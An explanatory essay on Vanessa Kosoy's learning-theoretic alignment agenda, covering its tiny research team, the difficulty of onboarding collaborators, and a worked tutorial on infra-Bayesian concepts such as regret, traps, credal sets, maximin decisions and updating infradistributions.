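# Training collaborators for mathematical alignment agendas built by one person

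## What a one-founder mathematical agenda is, and who works on the main example

AI alignment is the study of how to make AI systems do what their designers or users want. Most alignment researchers train and test existing models. A smaller number work with definitions and theorems, because they doubt that anyone can be confident in a very capable system without a precise account of what an agent is and what it can learn. Some of this work has developed into agendas, which are sets of connected research problems with one goal. A few of them are largely the work of one person.

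The learning-theoretic agenda (LTA) is the clearest example of a mathematical agenda built by one person. Vanessa Kosoy, who came to alignment from software engineering, published it in 2018 as a programme to develop a mathematical theory of agents with limited computing power and how to align them. Its best-known part is infra-Bayesianism, which she developed with Alex Appel (Diffractor online). Eight years later, the group working on the agenda has two known members.

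A one-founder agenda has three features. One person, the founder, supplied most of the definitions, problems and theorems. The results depend on one another, so a newcomer cannot understand the latest without the earlier ones. Few other people can extend the work, however many have read it. Information theory began with a single author but lacked the third feature. Claude Shannon laid it out in a paper he wrote alone in 1948, and within a few years other people were proving new theorems in it without his help.

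### From reader to independent contributor

Onboarding is the path from interested reader to independent contributor, meaning someone who produces new results without the founder supplying the problem and the method. It has four stages: reading the material, understanding it, solving a problem someone else has set, and choosing one's own problem.

People can stop at any of these stages. One reader was still at the first stage when reviewing the series that began in 2020 with Diffractor and Kosoy's *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*. The review, posted beneath that introduction, called the series a favourite among that year's work on the foundations of agency, "and I say this without actually understanding it".

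The teaching material falls roughly into stages. The first is self-study from *Learning-Theoretic Agenda Reading List* (Kosoy, 2023), which includes many papers on reinforcement learning (the theory of agents that learn from reward) by people with no part in the agenda. *Infra-Exercises, Part 1* (Diffractor, Parker and Garrod, 2022) is for readers who can follow the theory and want to develop their own proofs in it. Kosoy has also mentored scholars on research-level problems at MATS, a fellowship that pairs aspiring alignment researchers with mentors for some months.

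Choosing one's own problem is harder to teach. It takes a sense of which open questions the rest of the theory depends on, and a scholar who has solved a problem that Kosoy set has not yet shown that they could have set it. This matters for judging recruitment efforts because a good explainer can help readers understand the theory, and a fellowship can lead to several solved problems, without either producing an independent contributor.

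### What Kosoy hopes to prove

Kosoy wants theorems showing that if certain stated assumptions about the world, the user and the machine hold, an AI built to a given design will act on what its user values. Kosoy's funding proposal, *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents*, gives two uses for the theory. One is to analyze rigorously how an unaligned agent could become a threat, and the other is to prove formally that an alignment protocol works "under clear, well-defined assumptions".

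Kosoy explains most directly why she wants proof in an online exchange, in *Vanessa Kosoy's Shortform*, about what a project with a superintelligent AI should promise the rest of the world. She argued that such a project could live with a good deal of uncertainty about its circumstances, but would have to know in advance that its AI was aligned. Asked what evidence could show that, she answered "a lot of detailed mathematical theory", with computational experiments and other sciences, such as physics and evolutionary biology, validating the theory's modelling assumptions.

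There is also a simpler argument for precise definitions. Petillo, in *Interview with Vanessa Kosoy*, points out that anyone can discuss what it means for a machine to have goals or understand something while such questions stay philosophical, but that the same lack of precision makes them intractable. Defining the terms mathematically excludes some people from the discussion but allows the others to prove results.

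Kosoy cannot take the theorems she needs directly from existing learning theory, because many of its guarantees depend on realizability, the assumption that the true environment is one of the hypotheses the agent considers. Diffractor and Kosoy argue that this assumption must fail for an AI acting in the real world, because the world contains the AI itself and can contain other agents more complex than it is. They developed infra-Bayesianism to address this problem. In it, a hypothesis can describe some property of the world and leave the rest open, and the guarantees are lower bounds on how well the agent performs.

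Kosoy (2025), in *Gauging Interest for a Learning-Theoretic Agenda Mentorship Programme*, called the LTA "our last best chance for solving the technical alignment problem" and held that governance, even if it succeeds, will only buy time. This is her opinion of a programme she founded. A much weaker claim would justify training successors, since even a modest chance that the programme works would be a good reason not to let it depend on one person.

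The agenda's goal is a theorem that does not exist yet. Its candidate for an alignment protocol is Physicalist Superimitation, under which an AI would learn its user's values and act on them. Kosoy (2023) described it as "hypothesized" in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*.

### How the agenda grew

Kosoy took up alignment research around 2015. By the time Filan (2021) interviewed her for AXRP, a podcast on AI risk, she was doing it full-time and was a research associate at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit known for theoretical work on alignment. The 2018 agenda set out her programme. The part that made the programme known came two years later and began as a much smaller task.

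Appel had decided that Kosoy's scattered posts on "incomplete models" deserved one short, central write-up. When they went into the details, the mathematics did not quite work. Kosoy then found a more general structure that contained the earlier ideas as special cases, and the write-up turned into five months of work and a series of long posts, which began to appear in August 2020.

The introduction to the series is unusually frank about who did what. Appel "typed everything up and fleshed out the proof sketches", while Kosoy "originated almost all of the ideas and theorems". The same paragraph describes the series as a true joint effort that would not exist without both of them. These statements are compatible because a proof sketch can leave out most of the argument, and whoever fills it in has to be able to prove the theorem. Appel's share was therefore mathematical work, though the direction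 of the theory came from Kosoy. Three other people commented on drafts or helped with the editing.

Appel also warned readers that they would have to learn "a tower of novel concepts that build on each other". Hoping to find collaborators, Appel invited those with the right mathematics to a group reading on a chat server. According to the introduction, there was plenty of shovel-ready work.

On 30 November 2021 Kosoy published infra-Bayesian physicalism, a theory of how an agent that is itself a physical part of the world should form beliefs about that world, a problem usually called naturalized induction. Filan's second interview, *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022), covers the theory and includes a discussion of how infra-Bayesian research gets produced. Physicalism builds on the mathematics from 2020, and the alignment protocol, Physicalist Superimitation, builds on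 physicalism. Someone who wants to work on the protocol, the part nearest to the agenda's purpose, therefore has to learn two theories first.

Many readers of Kosoy's main post on physicalism may not have gone on to the proofs, judging by votes on the forum. Her author page lists the main post, a 42-minute read, at 114 points, and the two companion posts containing the proofs, 46 minutes in total, at 9 points each. This gap exaggerates the loss of readers because people seldom vote for an appendix, but an independent contributor would need to have worked through the proofs.

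Kosoy's April 2023 status report, which describes Physicalist Superimitation, sets out the agenda's key problems, the insights so far and the directions she knew of for further work. Seven people, including her spouse, reviewed the draft, but five years after first stating the agenda, Kosoy was still the only author of its overview.

Since then more of the output has gone through academic channels. In May 2024 Kosoy posted her master's thesis on an infra-Bayesian version of a standard learning problem. It bounds the agent's regret, which is how much worse a policy does than the best policy for its environment. She is now a doctoral student in Shay Moran's group at the Technion, and describes her doctoral research and her work on the agenda as the same thing. Appel presented a paper on robust decision-making at the 2025 Conference on Learning Theory (COLT), one of the main venues for this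 kind of mathematics, and Kosoy's "Ambiguous Online Learning" appears in the *Conference Program* for 2026. Learning theorists who have never heard of infra-Bayesianism can judge these results by their field's ordinary standards, which they could hardly do with the posts from 2020.

### Who works on it in late 2026

The agenda is based at the Computational Rational Agents Laboratory (CORAL), a small group that Kosoy leads. CORAL developed alongside the Association for Long Term Existence and Resilience (ALTER), an Israeli non-profit that works mainly on AI policy and has Kosoy as its director of AI research. At the end of 2024, ALTER reported that she was leading a project for Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency and managing a team based in the United States. ALTER (2025) reported that by the middle of that year her team had become a separate organisation, though ALTER still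 handled some of its administration.

The same update announced that Gergely Szucs, who had co-organised a lecture series on statistical learning theory for aspiring researchers, had left to pursue interests unrelated to mathematics or alignment. His departure was a serious loss for such a small group, but judging by the announcement, it had nothing to do with the quality of the theory or the teaching.

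The best evidence of who remains is Kosoy's proposal to hire a third researcher, which lists the team as "Vanessa Kosoy and Alex 'Diffractor' Appel". The proposal is undated, but it was probably written after Szucs left, since it leaves him out. It raised no money. In mid-2026 ALTER (2026) wrote that Kosoy "and the CoRAL research team" were making progress, with support until about the end of 2027, but named nobody else on the team. CORAL could have hired someone ALTER didn't mention, but Kosoy and Appel are the only two members who can be named from the evidence.

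Kosoy and Appel have planned enough work for a much larger group. They want to explain how learning algorithms use the fact that patterns in the world are built out of simpler patterns. They also want to develop a theory of agents that reason about their own reasoning and can avoid irreversible mistakes, and a theory of how several agents learn about one another.

Besides these two, other people are more loosely involved. In 2025 Kosoy was mentoring Matthias Mayer through PIBBSS, a research fellowship in AI safety, and working with Jean-Marie Droz on ambidistributions, a further piece of the theory. At the end of that year ALTER (2025) referred to her research "with several others". Brittany Gelb wrote *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism*, the introduction now recommended as a starting point in place of the 2020 posts. Kosoy offered places at PIBBSS again for the summer of 2026.

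It is harder to tell how many of these people are independent contributors. A fellow with a mentor is, by design, still solving set problems, and a collaboration with the founder does not show what the collaborator would do alone. Appel is the strongest candidate. When Kosoy announced the robust decision-making paper, she emphasized that Appel was its first author. Theorists often list authors alphabetically, which would also have put Appel ahead of Kosoy, but she would have had little reason to emphasize the order if it were only alphabetical. First authorship does not settle who found the problem, however, and since 2020 neither of them has published as exact an account of how they divide the work.

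In software engineering, a project's bus factor is the smallest number of people whose departure would stall it. CORAL has two known members, and one of them originated nearly all of the early theory, so its bus factor is at most two and quite possibly one.

Kosoy has been trying to change that for years. Of the twenty posts on her author page from November 2021 to June 2025, five advertise a job, a prize or a mentorship. There are several possible reasons why so few people have joined. The founding texts may be so dense that able readers give up before they reach a problem they could work on. Or the right people may be out there and need little guidance, in which case the difficulty is finding them, and a well-designed prize could do that. Successors to a theory like this may instead need long training by the founder, and Kosoy may have given too little of it. Mathematicians may also have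 looked at the theory and concluded that it has delivered too little to justify years of their time. Lack of money may be another reason, since funding was missing both for the third researcher and for the mentorship programme that Kosoy had planned for 2025.

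## What a newcomer to infra-Bayesianism has to learn

Infra-Bayesianism extends the theory of reinforcement learning, so a newcomer has to learn that theory first. They then have to learn where it stops giving guarantees, how sets of probability distributions help, and why an agent that uses such sets needs a new rule for learning from evidence. Small numerical examples can explain most of these ideas.

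### Environments, policies and regret

Gelb's *An Introduction to Reinforcement Learning for Understanding Infra-Bayesianism* (2025) starts with a bird that can step on any of three levers. Levers 1, 2 and 3 release seeds with probabilities 0.9, 0.5 and 0.3 respectively, but the bird does not know these probabilities. At each time step it takes an action (stepping on a lever) and receives an observation (seeds or no seeds). A history is the list of actions and observations so far.

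An environment is a function μ(o | h, a) that gives the probability of each observation o after history h and action a. In the bird's environment, these probabilities depend only on the latest action, but in another environment a lever might work less well just after the bird had used it. A policy is a function π(a | h) that gives the probability of each action after history h. Together, a policy and an environment determine the probability of every history. If the bird is equally likely to choose Lever 1 or Lever 2 first, the probability that it steps on Lever 1 and gets nothing is 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05.

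To compare policies we need a score. Each time step t has a loss ℓₜ, here 0 for seeds and 1 for no seeds, and the total loss L adds these up with a discount γ between 0 and 1:

L = (1 − γ)(ℓ₀ + γℓ₁ + γ²ℓ₂ + …)

The factor 1 − γ keeps the total between 0 and 1. When γ is close to 1, the distant future counts almost as much as the present, so the agent loses little by experimenting.

Write E(π, μ) for the expected total loss of policy π in environment μ. Regret is the difference between this loss and the smallest loss that any policy could achieve there:

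Reg(π, μ) = E(π, μ) − min over all π′ of E(π′, μ)

A bird that always steps on Lever 3 has an expected loss of 0.7. The best policy, always stepping on Lever 1, has an expected loss of 0.1, so the bird's regret is 0.6.

The bird cannot simply adopt the best policy, because it does not know which lever is best. What it can hope for is to find out at little cost. A class of environments is learnable if there is a family of policies πᵧ, one for each discount, such that for every environment μ in the class

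Reg(πᵧ, μ) → 0 as γ → 1

The same πᵧ has to work in all the environments, since the agent doesn't know which one it is in. Lever machines are learnable because the bird can try each lever many times and then settle on the one that did best. As γ approaches 1, it can run more trials while spending a smaller share of its life on them.

A Bayesian agent also has a prior, which is a probability for each environment it considers, and its optimal policy minimises the expected loss averaged over that prior. The same introduction states a theorem that if a countable class of environments is learnable, and the prior gives every environment in it a positive probability, then the Bayes-optimal policies learn the class. Infra-Bayesianism has a theorem of the same form for its own kind of hypothesis.

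### Traps

A class of only two environments can be unlearnable. For example, in one environment, an agent that goes left on its first move enters heaven, with a loss of 0 at every step, and an agent that goes right enters hell, with a loss of 1 at every step. In the other environment, the directions are swapped. The agent's later moves don't affect its loss in either environment.

Suppose a policy goes left first with probability p. Its regret is 1 − p in the first environment and p in the second. These add up to 1, so its regret is at least 1/2 in one of the environments. This bound doesn't depend on the discount. A longer time horizon doesn't help because the agent learns which environment it is in only after making the choice that determines its regret.

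A prior does not help either. An agent that assigns probability 0.4 to the first environment and 0.6 to the second will go right. That policy is Bayes-optimal, but it has a 40% chance of leading to permanent hell, and its expected regret stays at 0.4 however close γ is to 1.

Hell is a trap, a state that permanently keeps regret away from zero. The real world contains many traps, such as death. Infra-Bayesianism does not remove this problem, and its learnability theorems also need classes without traps, so Kosoy and Appel still plan to develop a theory of avoiding irreversible mistakes.

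### Why the true environment is missing

All the guarantees so far assume realizability. In *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* (2025), Gelb uses coin flips to show what can happen when the true environment is not among the agent's hypotheses. The agent assumes the flips are independent and the coin has some fixed bias, with every bias equally likely. After seeing k heads in n flips, it assigns a probability of (k + 1)/(n + 2) to heads on the next flip, following Laplace's rule of succession.

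If the coin has a fixed bias, this estimate converges to it. If the flips alternate, the estimate converges to 1/2, which misses the pattern but is the best approximation among the hypotheses. If the flips come in runs that double in length (one head, two tails, four heads, eight tails and so on), the estimate keeps swinging between roughly 1/3 and 2/3. The first 15 flips include ten tails, so the agent gives tails a probability of 11/17, or about 0.65, just before a run of sixteen heads. Each time, the agent is wrong for about twice as long as before.

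An agent could add doubling runs to its list of hypotheses, but it cannot add every hypothesis. Evaluating a hypothesis takes computation, so an agent cannot use an exact model of a process that needs more computation than the agent has. Since the world contains the agent, an exact model of the world would include an exact model of the agent and much else. This limit, which Gelb calls irreflexivity, especially matters for an AI that modifies itself, since it would need a model of itself to do so.

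A commenter on the post objected that a learner can sometimes identify a process it could never simulate. Suppose a black box takes in a network of points and lines and returns either the size of the largest group of points that are all connected to one another, or the size of the largest group with no connections between them. Both numbers are very hard to compute in general. But a learner who submits n points with every possible line drawn in will get back either n or 1, and can tell at once which function is in the box. The reply was that the example is valid but contrived. Escaping the problem in practice would require a class of hypotheses that someone could write down, that an agent could learn, and that contained an exact description of the universe. The argument from computing power therefore doesn't hold in every case, but the objection gives little reason to expect realizability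 in the real world.

### Credal sets and the maximin rule

Infra-Bayesianism lets a hypothesis be incomplete. The simplest such hypothesis is a credal set, a closed and convex set of probability distributions. Convex means any mixture of two members is also a member, and closed means the set includes its limits. Suppose we know only that an urn holds 100 balls, at most 25 of them red. The matching credal set contains every distribution in which the probability of drawing red is at most 1/4. No member counts as more likely than another. Economists call this Knightian uncertainty, after Frank Knight, who distinguished it from risks with known odds.

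Diffractor and Kosoy give "every other bit is a 0" as an example of a property that an agent could learn without learning the whole environment. If the even-numbered bits of an infinite sequence are all 0 and the odd-numbered bits are arbitrary, the hypothesis is the set of all distributions over sequences that make the even bits 0 with certainty. This set is convex because a mixture of any two such distributions also makes the even bits 0. It contains the true process however complicated the odd bits are, even if no computer could generate them.

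An agent with a set of distributions cannot maximise expected value in the usual way, since each member may give a different one. The maximin rule tells it to choose the policy whose worst expected value is highest:

choose π to maximise min over μ in C of V(π, μ)

Here C is the credal set and V(π, μ) is the expected payoff, counted as a gain. Writers who count losses call the same rule minimax. Infra-Bayesian texts often call the minimum Murphy, as if an opponent were choosing the worst distribution. There need not be such an opponent, and without one the agent will usually do better than its guarantee.

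Suppose that on each bit the agent can either pass or bet, gaining 1 if it is right and losing 1 if it is wrong. On even bits it should bet on 0, which always wins. On odd bits, any bet loses in some member of the set, so betting cannot raise its guaranteed winnings and the agent may as well pass. This policy earns exactly 1 for every two bits, whatever the odd bits are.

Gelb's example of a clever opponent shows how the rule can protect an agent. There are two yes-or-no questions, each equally likely to have either answer, and a very good predictor called Omega decides which one to ask. A bettor gains $1.10 for a right answer and loses $1 for a wrong one. Bob, a Bayesian, assumes that his answer has no influence on the truth and puts his chance of being right at one half, so he expects to gain five cents and bets. But his answers to the two questions would both be right only a quarter of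 the time. Otherwise Omega can ask one he would get wrong, so his expected loss is 47.5 cents per round (0.75 × $1 − 0.25 × $1.10). Ingrid, an infra-Bayesian, uses a credal set that leaves open how Omega picks the question. For every way of betting, the set contains a distribution with a negative expected payoff, so she declines and loses nothing.

In reinforcement learning an agent's actions affect what it sees, so an infra-Bayesian hypothesis has to say more than a single credal set can. It assigns a credal set of histories to each policy. Kosoy and Appel used to call such a hypothesis a belief function and now call it a law. If E(π, Λ) is the worst expected loss that law Λ allows for policy π, regret has the same form as before:

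Reg(π, Λ) = E(π, Λ) − min over all π′ of E(π′, Λ)

Learnability is also defined the same way, with laws in place of environments. If a class of laws is learnable and the true environment obeys one of them, an agent with a long enough horizon will do at least about as well as that law guarantees. The agent therefore needs only a true and useful partial description of the environment, rather than an exact one.

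The agent has an ordinary prior over laws and considers the worst case only within each one. This answers an objection newcomers often raise at this point, that an agent that always prepares for the worst would be paralysed because a meteor might strike at any moment. Suppose the agent gives a probability of 0.95 to a law under which the levers work normally, and 0.05 to a law under which anything might happen. Under the second law, every policy has a worst case of 0. A policy with guaranteed value v under the first law therefore scores 0.95v overall, so the possible meteor doesn't affect which policy is best.

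Caution still means giving up some reward, and Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) measured this loss in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, using what they describe as the first proof-of-concept implementation. In one test, one arm of a gambling machine paid out with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and the other between 0.4 and 0.8. An unknown mechanism could change both probabilities at every step. The infra-Bayesian agent always chose the second arm, which guaranteed an average of at least 0.4, and would have kept choosing it even if the first had paid more for a long time. A Bayesian agent with a uniform prior would also have chosen the second arm. The Bayesian agents that did worse had priors concentrated on a single corner of the allowed range, so the test shows how much a Bayesian agent depends on its prior, not that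 every reasonable prior fails.

Another of their tests better shows how much regret the maximin rule can avoid or add. In risky worlds, the arm that gave rewards more often also had some chance of a loss of 1,000. Regret was summed over many steps, so it could exceed 1. When 99% of worlds were risky but a Bayesian agent had put the chance at 1%, its median regret was 609.6, against 9.6 for both the infra-Bayesian agent and a Bayesian with the correct prior. When only 1% of worlds were risky, the infra-Bayesian agent had a median regret of 39.6, against 0.4 for a well-informed Bayesian. The maximin rule is therefore most useful to an agent that has no good grounds for its prior, and wasteful for one that does.

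### Updating on evidence

A Bayesian agent learns by conditioning, which means discarding the possibilities that the evidence has ruled out and rescaling the probabilities of the rest so that they add up to 1. Doing this to every distribution in a credal set can produce a result that contradicts the agent's own plans. Economists who study maximin preferences know this problem well, and Kovach (2021) notes that such preferences have no obvious counterpart to Bayes' rule.

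Suppose an agent has two candidate distributions, A and B, over three outcomes, E1, E2 and N. Under A, E1 and N each have probability 0.5. Under B, E2 has probability 0.01 and N has probability 0.99. If N happens, the agent receives a reward of 0.5 and has nothing to decide. If E1 or E2 happens, the agent learns only that one of them did, and must choose between two acts. The risky act gives a reward of 1 if E1 happened and 0 if E2 happened, while the safe act gives 0.4 either way.

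Before seeing anything, the agent can calculate the value of each plan. The risky plan has a value of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75 under A and 0.99 × 0.5 = 0.495 under B. The safe plan has a value of 0.45 under A and 0.499 under B. The table compares these plans' worst cases with what the agent would calculate after learning "E1 or E2", using three ways of updating. Each pair of numbers gives the value under A first.

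| Method | Risky act | Safe act | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning ahead | min(0.75, 0.495) = 0.495 | min(0.45, 0.499) = 0.45 | Risky |
| Conditioning A and B separately | min(1, 0) = 0 | min(0.4, 0.4) = 0.4 | Safe |
| Keeping the original probabilities | min(0.5, 0) = 0 | min(0.2, 0.004) = 0.004 | Safe |
| Also keeping the value of N | min(0.75, 0.495) = 0.495 | min(0.45, 0.499) = 0.45 | Risky |

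Conditioning turns A into certainty of E1 and B into certainty of E2. The agent then takes B as seriously as A, although B assigned the evidence a probability of only 0.01. It drops its original plan, even though that plan already allowed for this evidence. An agent that never drops its plan in this way is dynamically consistent.

Skipping the rescaling does not fix this on its own. A then keeps a weight of 0.5 on E1 and B a weight of only 0.01 on E2, but the agent still chooses the safe act. B's weight is so small that every payoff under B is close to zero, which makes B look like the worst case whatever the agent does. In the original plan, the expected payoff under B was almost half a point because N was so likely, so the agent also has to remember that value.

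An infradistribution stores it. Its members are pairs (m, b), where m is a measure, meaning a distribution whose weights need not add up to 1, and b is the value expected from the branches that did not happen. An act with payoffs f has the value

min over all pairs of m(f) + b

where m(f) is the sum of the payoffs weighted by m. After the evidence, A becomes a weight of 0.5 on E1 with b = 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. B becomes a weight of 0.01 on E2 with b = 0.99 × 0.5 = 0.495. These pairs give the last row of the table, and the agent sticks to its plan.

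In a slightly simplified version of the notation used by Aryal and colleagues, the general rule is

(m, b) → (mL, b + m((1 − L)g))

where L is 1 on outcomes that fit the evidence and 0 on the others, and g gives the payoffs in the branches that the evidence ruled out. The rule cuts m down to the part that fits the evidence and adds the expected payoff of the rest to b.

The agent then rescales all the pairs together, so that an act that always pays 0 is worth 0 and one that always pays 1 is worth 1. In the example, it subtracts 0.25 from each b, then divides every weight and every b by 0.255. A then has a weight of about 1.96 on E1 and b = 0, and B has a weight of about 0.04 on E2 and b = 0.96. A weight of 1.96 cannot be a probability, and a newcomer has to get used to such numbers. The risky act is now worth about 0.96 and the safe act about 0.78, so their order has not changed.

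Diffractor and Kosoy give an example in which only b matters. The agent sees a fair coin land and then says "heads" or "tails". In the first environment, it earns 1 for matching the coin and 0 otherwise. In the second, it earns 0.5 whenever the coin lands tails; when the coin lands heads, it earns 1 for saying "tails" and 0 for saying "heads". The best plan is to always say "tails", which has a worst-case expected reward of 0.5, compared with 0.25 for matching the coin. If the coin lands heads, ordinary conditioning leaves the agent indifferent between its two answers, and both environments gave heads the same probability. The agent prefers "tails" again if it also remembers that the tails branch contributed 0.5 to its expected reward in the first environment and 0.25 in the second.

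Consistency requires giving up the separation between beliefs and preferences. If the payoff for N had been 0 instead of 0.5 in the example with A and B, the safe plan would have been better from the start, with a worst case of 0.004 compared with 0. So the right choice after "E1 or E2" depends on what the agent would have received in a branch that it now knows did not happen. Some readers have asked why an agent should care about this once it has the evidence. The best answer comes from learning theory, where regret is a measure of a whole policy from the starting point. An agent that departs from its plan whenever evidence arrives may therefore lose the plan's guarantee.

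The economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler had already published an equivalent of this update rule in "Updating Ambiguous Beliefs" (*Journal of Economic Theory*, 1993). They described beliefs through preferences between actions rather than through pairs of measures and numbers. A newcomer from mathematical economics may therefore already know the hardest idea in this part of the theory under another name. Infra-Bayesianism's larger contribution was to combine imprecise beliefs with reinforcement learning, where an agent acts many times and the theory has to bound its regret.

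### From two pairs to the general theory

Two pairs were enough for the example, but the general definition allows infinitely many. Under the 2020 version of the definition, a set of pairs must meet seven conditions to count as an infradistribution. For instance, it must be closed and convex, and scaled so that constant payoffs of 0 and 1 have the values 0 and 1. It must also contain every pair that could be added without lowering the worst case of any act, which ensures that two different infradistributions always assign different values to some act. Part of the construction uses signed measures, which can give an outcome a negative weight.

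We can also describe the same object by listing the value of every act instead of listing the pairs. With an ordinary probability distribution these values are linear, so a half share in each of two bets is worth the average of the two. With an infradistribution they are concave, so the combination can be worth more than the average. For example, if nothing is known about a coin, a bet that pays 1 on heads has a worst case of 0, and so does a bet that pays 1 on tails, but half of each pays 0.5 for certain. The Legendre–Fenchel duality theorem guarantees that the two descriptions contain the same information. Researchers switch between them all the time, because a proof that takes pages in one can take a few lines in the other. A reader who knows only elementary probability will probably get stuck here, since the proofs use functional analysis, the study of infinite-dimensional spaces of functions.

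Computing with these objects can be easier than defining them. The raw update maps straight lines to straight lines, so it creates no new corners in the set. Aryal and colleagues could therefore store only the corners that can affect a worst case. Their program handles small problems with finitely many outcomes, and they leave larger problems to future work.

The newcomer next learns to handle environments that react to an agent's policy. The standard example is Newcomb's problem. In the version that Aryal and colleagues used, a transparent box holds $1, and an opaque box holds $10 if a predictor expected the agent to take only the opaque box, and nothing otherwise. If the predictor is perfect, an agent that takes only the opaque box gets $10 and an agent that takes both gets $1. Yet the opaque box is already full or empty when the agent chooses, so taking both always seems to add a dollar.

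Diffractor and Kosoy handle this with what they call the Nirvana trick. They replace the predictor with two environments, each with a fixed prediction, and give the agent an infinite reward if the prediction is wrong. Taking one box then yields $10 in one environment and an infinite reward in the other, so its worst case is $10. Taking both boxes yields an infinite reward or $1, so its worst case is $1. The worst case never involves a wrong prediction, so the agent behaves as if the predictor were perfect. Diffractor and Kosoy admit that infinite rewards make the mathematics ugly. They also describe a tidier version, in which a wrong prediction earns the highest ordinary reward forever, but it covers fewer problems.

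The program by Aryal and colleagues instead lets the prediction depend directly on the agent's policy. The agent takes one box whenever the predictor is right more than 55% of the time, which is the correct threshold for these payoffs. However, the agent knows the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy from the start, so this result doesn't test its ability to learn.

*Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism* has five parts. The first three cover the motivation, then reinforcement learning, then credal sets. The fourth introduces supra-MDPs, which model an environment that moves between states, using a credal set instead of exact probabilities for each move. The fifth combines a version of these models with objects more general than credal sets, and covers an agent that repeatedly faces Newcomb's problem and its relatives. Someone who finishes all five parts has reached the tools that current research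 uses, but still has to learn physicalism and the alignment protocol.

### The reading list

Kosoy's reading list covers what a newcomer should know from other fields. It contains sixteen books and seven papers, not counting alternatives, bonus items and a set of video lectures, and none of them are about infra-Bayesianism. The list does not separate what beginners need from what researchers need. In the table, the basics are regret, learnability, credal sets and the maximin rule, and the frontier is everything from general infradistributions onwards. Both this division and the account of what each field is for are rough.

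| Field | On the list | Main use | Needed for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 1 book | Showing that averages and beliefs converge | Basics |
| Game theory | 1 book | The maximin rule, and later several agents learning about one another | Basics |
| Decision processes | 2 books | Environments that move between states | Basics |
| Statistical learning and bandits | 2 books | Learnability and regret | Basics |
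| Functional analysis | 1 book | The two descriptions of an infradistribution | Frontier |
| Theoretical computer science | 3 books | Limits on computation, and formal languages for structured hypotheses | Frontier |
| Information theory | 1 book | Measuring how much an observation reveals | Frontier |
| Category theory | 1 book | Carrying constructions over from ordinary probability | Frontier |
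| Learning automata and repeated games | 2 books | Agents that learn structured environments or face opponents | Frontier |
| Universal artificial intelligence | 1 book | The ideal Bayesian agent, for comparison | Frontier |
| Reinforcement learning theory | 1 book, 6 papers | Proving new regret bounds | Frontier |
| Decision theory | 1 paper | Newcomb's problem and its relatives | Frontier |

Kosoy lists sixteen books but picks out particular chapters or parts of twelve of them, so there is less to read than the number suggests. For example, she recommends Russell and Norvig's standard AI textbook mainly for chapter 17, and Cover and Thomas's book on information theory mainly for chapter 2. A mathematics graduate and a computer scientist will already know different parts of the material. But few degrees cover both functional analysis and regret bounds, and fewer still add category theory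 and tree automata (machines that process branching structures).

The basics need much less. Anyone comfortable with expected values and limits can follow the example with A and B. The first three parts of *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism* add some topology, mainly to prove that a best policy exists, and explain it as they go. The original 2020 posts on infradistributions assume that readers know topology and linear algebra, and explain functional analysis along the way.

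At the frontier, keeping up with other people's research is also difficult. The six papers on reinforcement learning date from 2005 to 2023. The latest, by Foster, Golowich and Han, bounds regret with a quantity called the decision-estimation coefficient. Appel and Kosoy extended this quantity to imprecise hypotheses in their 2025 work on robust decision-making. To improve on their result, a newcomer has to understand both the original method and the infra-Bayesian version.

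Kosoy had previously sent the list only to people who asked, because she thought many of the entries might not be the best sources on their topics, and she had not read all of them cover to cover. She decided that a flawed list was better than none, so she published it with these warnings and invited readers to suggest replacements. When the list was later nominated for the forum's annual review of its best posts, she was puzzled because she saw it as only a self-study list. She also wrote that she still used it with her MATS scholars and kept it more or less up to date, and that there were now video lectures to go with it.

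## The view that unclear writing keeps people out

Some people who knew enough mathematics to learn infra-Bayesianism, and wanted to, still gave up. In *Job Offering* (2022), Abram Demski, then a researcher at MIRI, blamed the writing. Demski was advertising for someone who could explain the theory better than its authors had.

### Demski's case

Demski thought highly of the theory. He compared it with logical induction, a method from MIRI for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them. Neither approach assumes realizability. But logical induction limits only an agent's prediction errors, while infra-Bayesianism also limits how much the agent loses through its decisions. An agent can predict accurately and still choose badly. For example, a bird that only ever steps on Lever 3 can learn exactly how often that lever releases seeds and never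 discover that Lever 1 is better.

Demski had talked to several people who "bounced off" the existing posts, and he was tempted to call this "a near-universal experience". Someone on the forum had asked whether Kosoy's long post on physicalism had been overlooked.

Demski's own case is the best evidence for this view. He had worked carefully through the first three posts and gone back to his notes more than once, but he still could not confidently use the ideas in his own research when they seemed relevant. He believed in the theory, did this kind of research for a living, and belonged to the institute where Kosoy was a research associate, so doubts about the theory, lack of money and lack of access to the founder are poor explanations of why he got stuck. If he struggled with the posts, many readers with less reason to persist probably did too.

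The authors partly agree that unclear writing keeps people out. Appel later reviewed the 2020 posts and thought that explaining the material from scratch would work better than many of them. A note at the top of Diffractor and Kosoy's introduction now directs newcomers elsewhere, because the series uses obsolete notation and was not designed for teaching.

Other readers wanted a better explanation too. LessWrong's *Infra-Bayesianism* page lists the advertisement at 130 points and the introduction to the 2020 series at 111.

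Demski advertised for someone who could fully understand the mathematics, judge how best to present it, and edit well. The mathematics was mainly topology, functional analysis, measure theory and convex analysis, with reinforcement learning theory as a bonus. The person would probably write explanations from the ground up, help with a textbook and an exercise sheet, and edit new posts. Anyone who could do all this could probably also have researched the theory, so the job drew on the same small pool of people as the agenda. The day after the advertisement appeared, Morgan Rogers (2022), in *Infrabayesianism*, passed it on to a chat server for category theorists, suggesting that its members might also be able to spot flaws in the theory's abstractions.

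### What readers proposed instead

One commenter thought the plan relied too much on a single person who understood everything. Teaching is easier to divide up than research, so the commenter suggested a wiki where readers could merge the existing introductions and gradually improve them. A wiki needs people to maintain it, however. The *infra-Bayesianism* entry on nLab, a wiki for category theory and related mathematics, is a stub of a few sentences. Its first sentence misspells the theory's name, and nobody has revised the entry since May 2023.

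Another commenter suggested a bounty. Someone replied that few people would take on such a long project for a chance at a prize that depended on a judge's taste. It might work better to pay for pieces that take a couple of weeks, then offer jobs to whoever did them well. A third commenter guessed that a few 100-hour tasks might cost $50,000 to $100,000.

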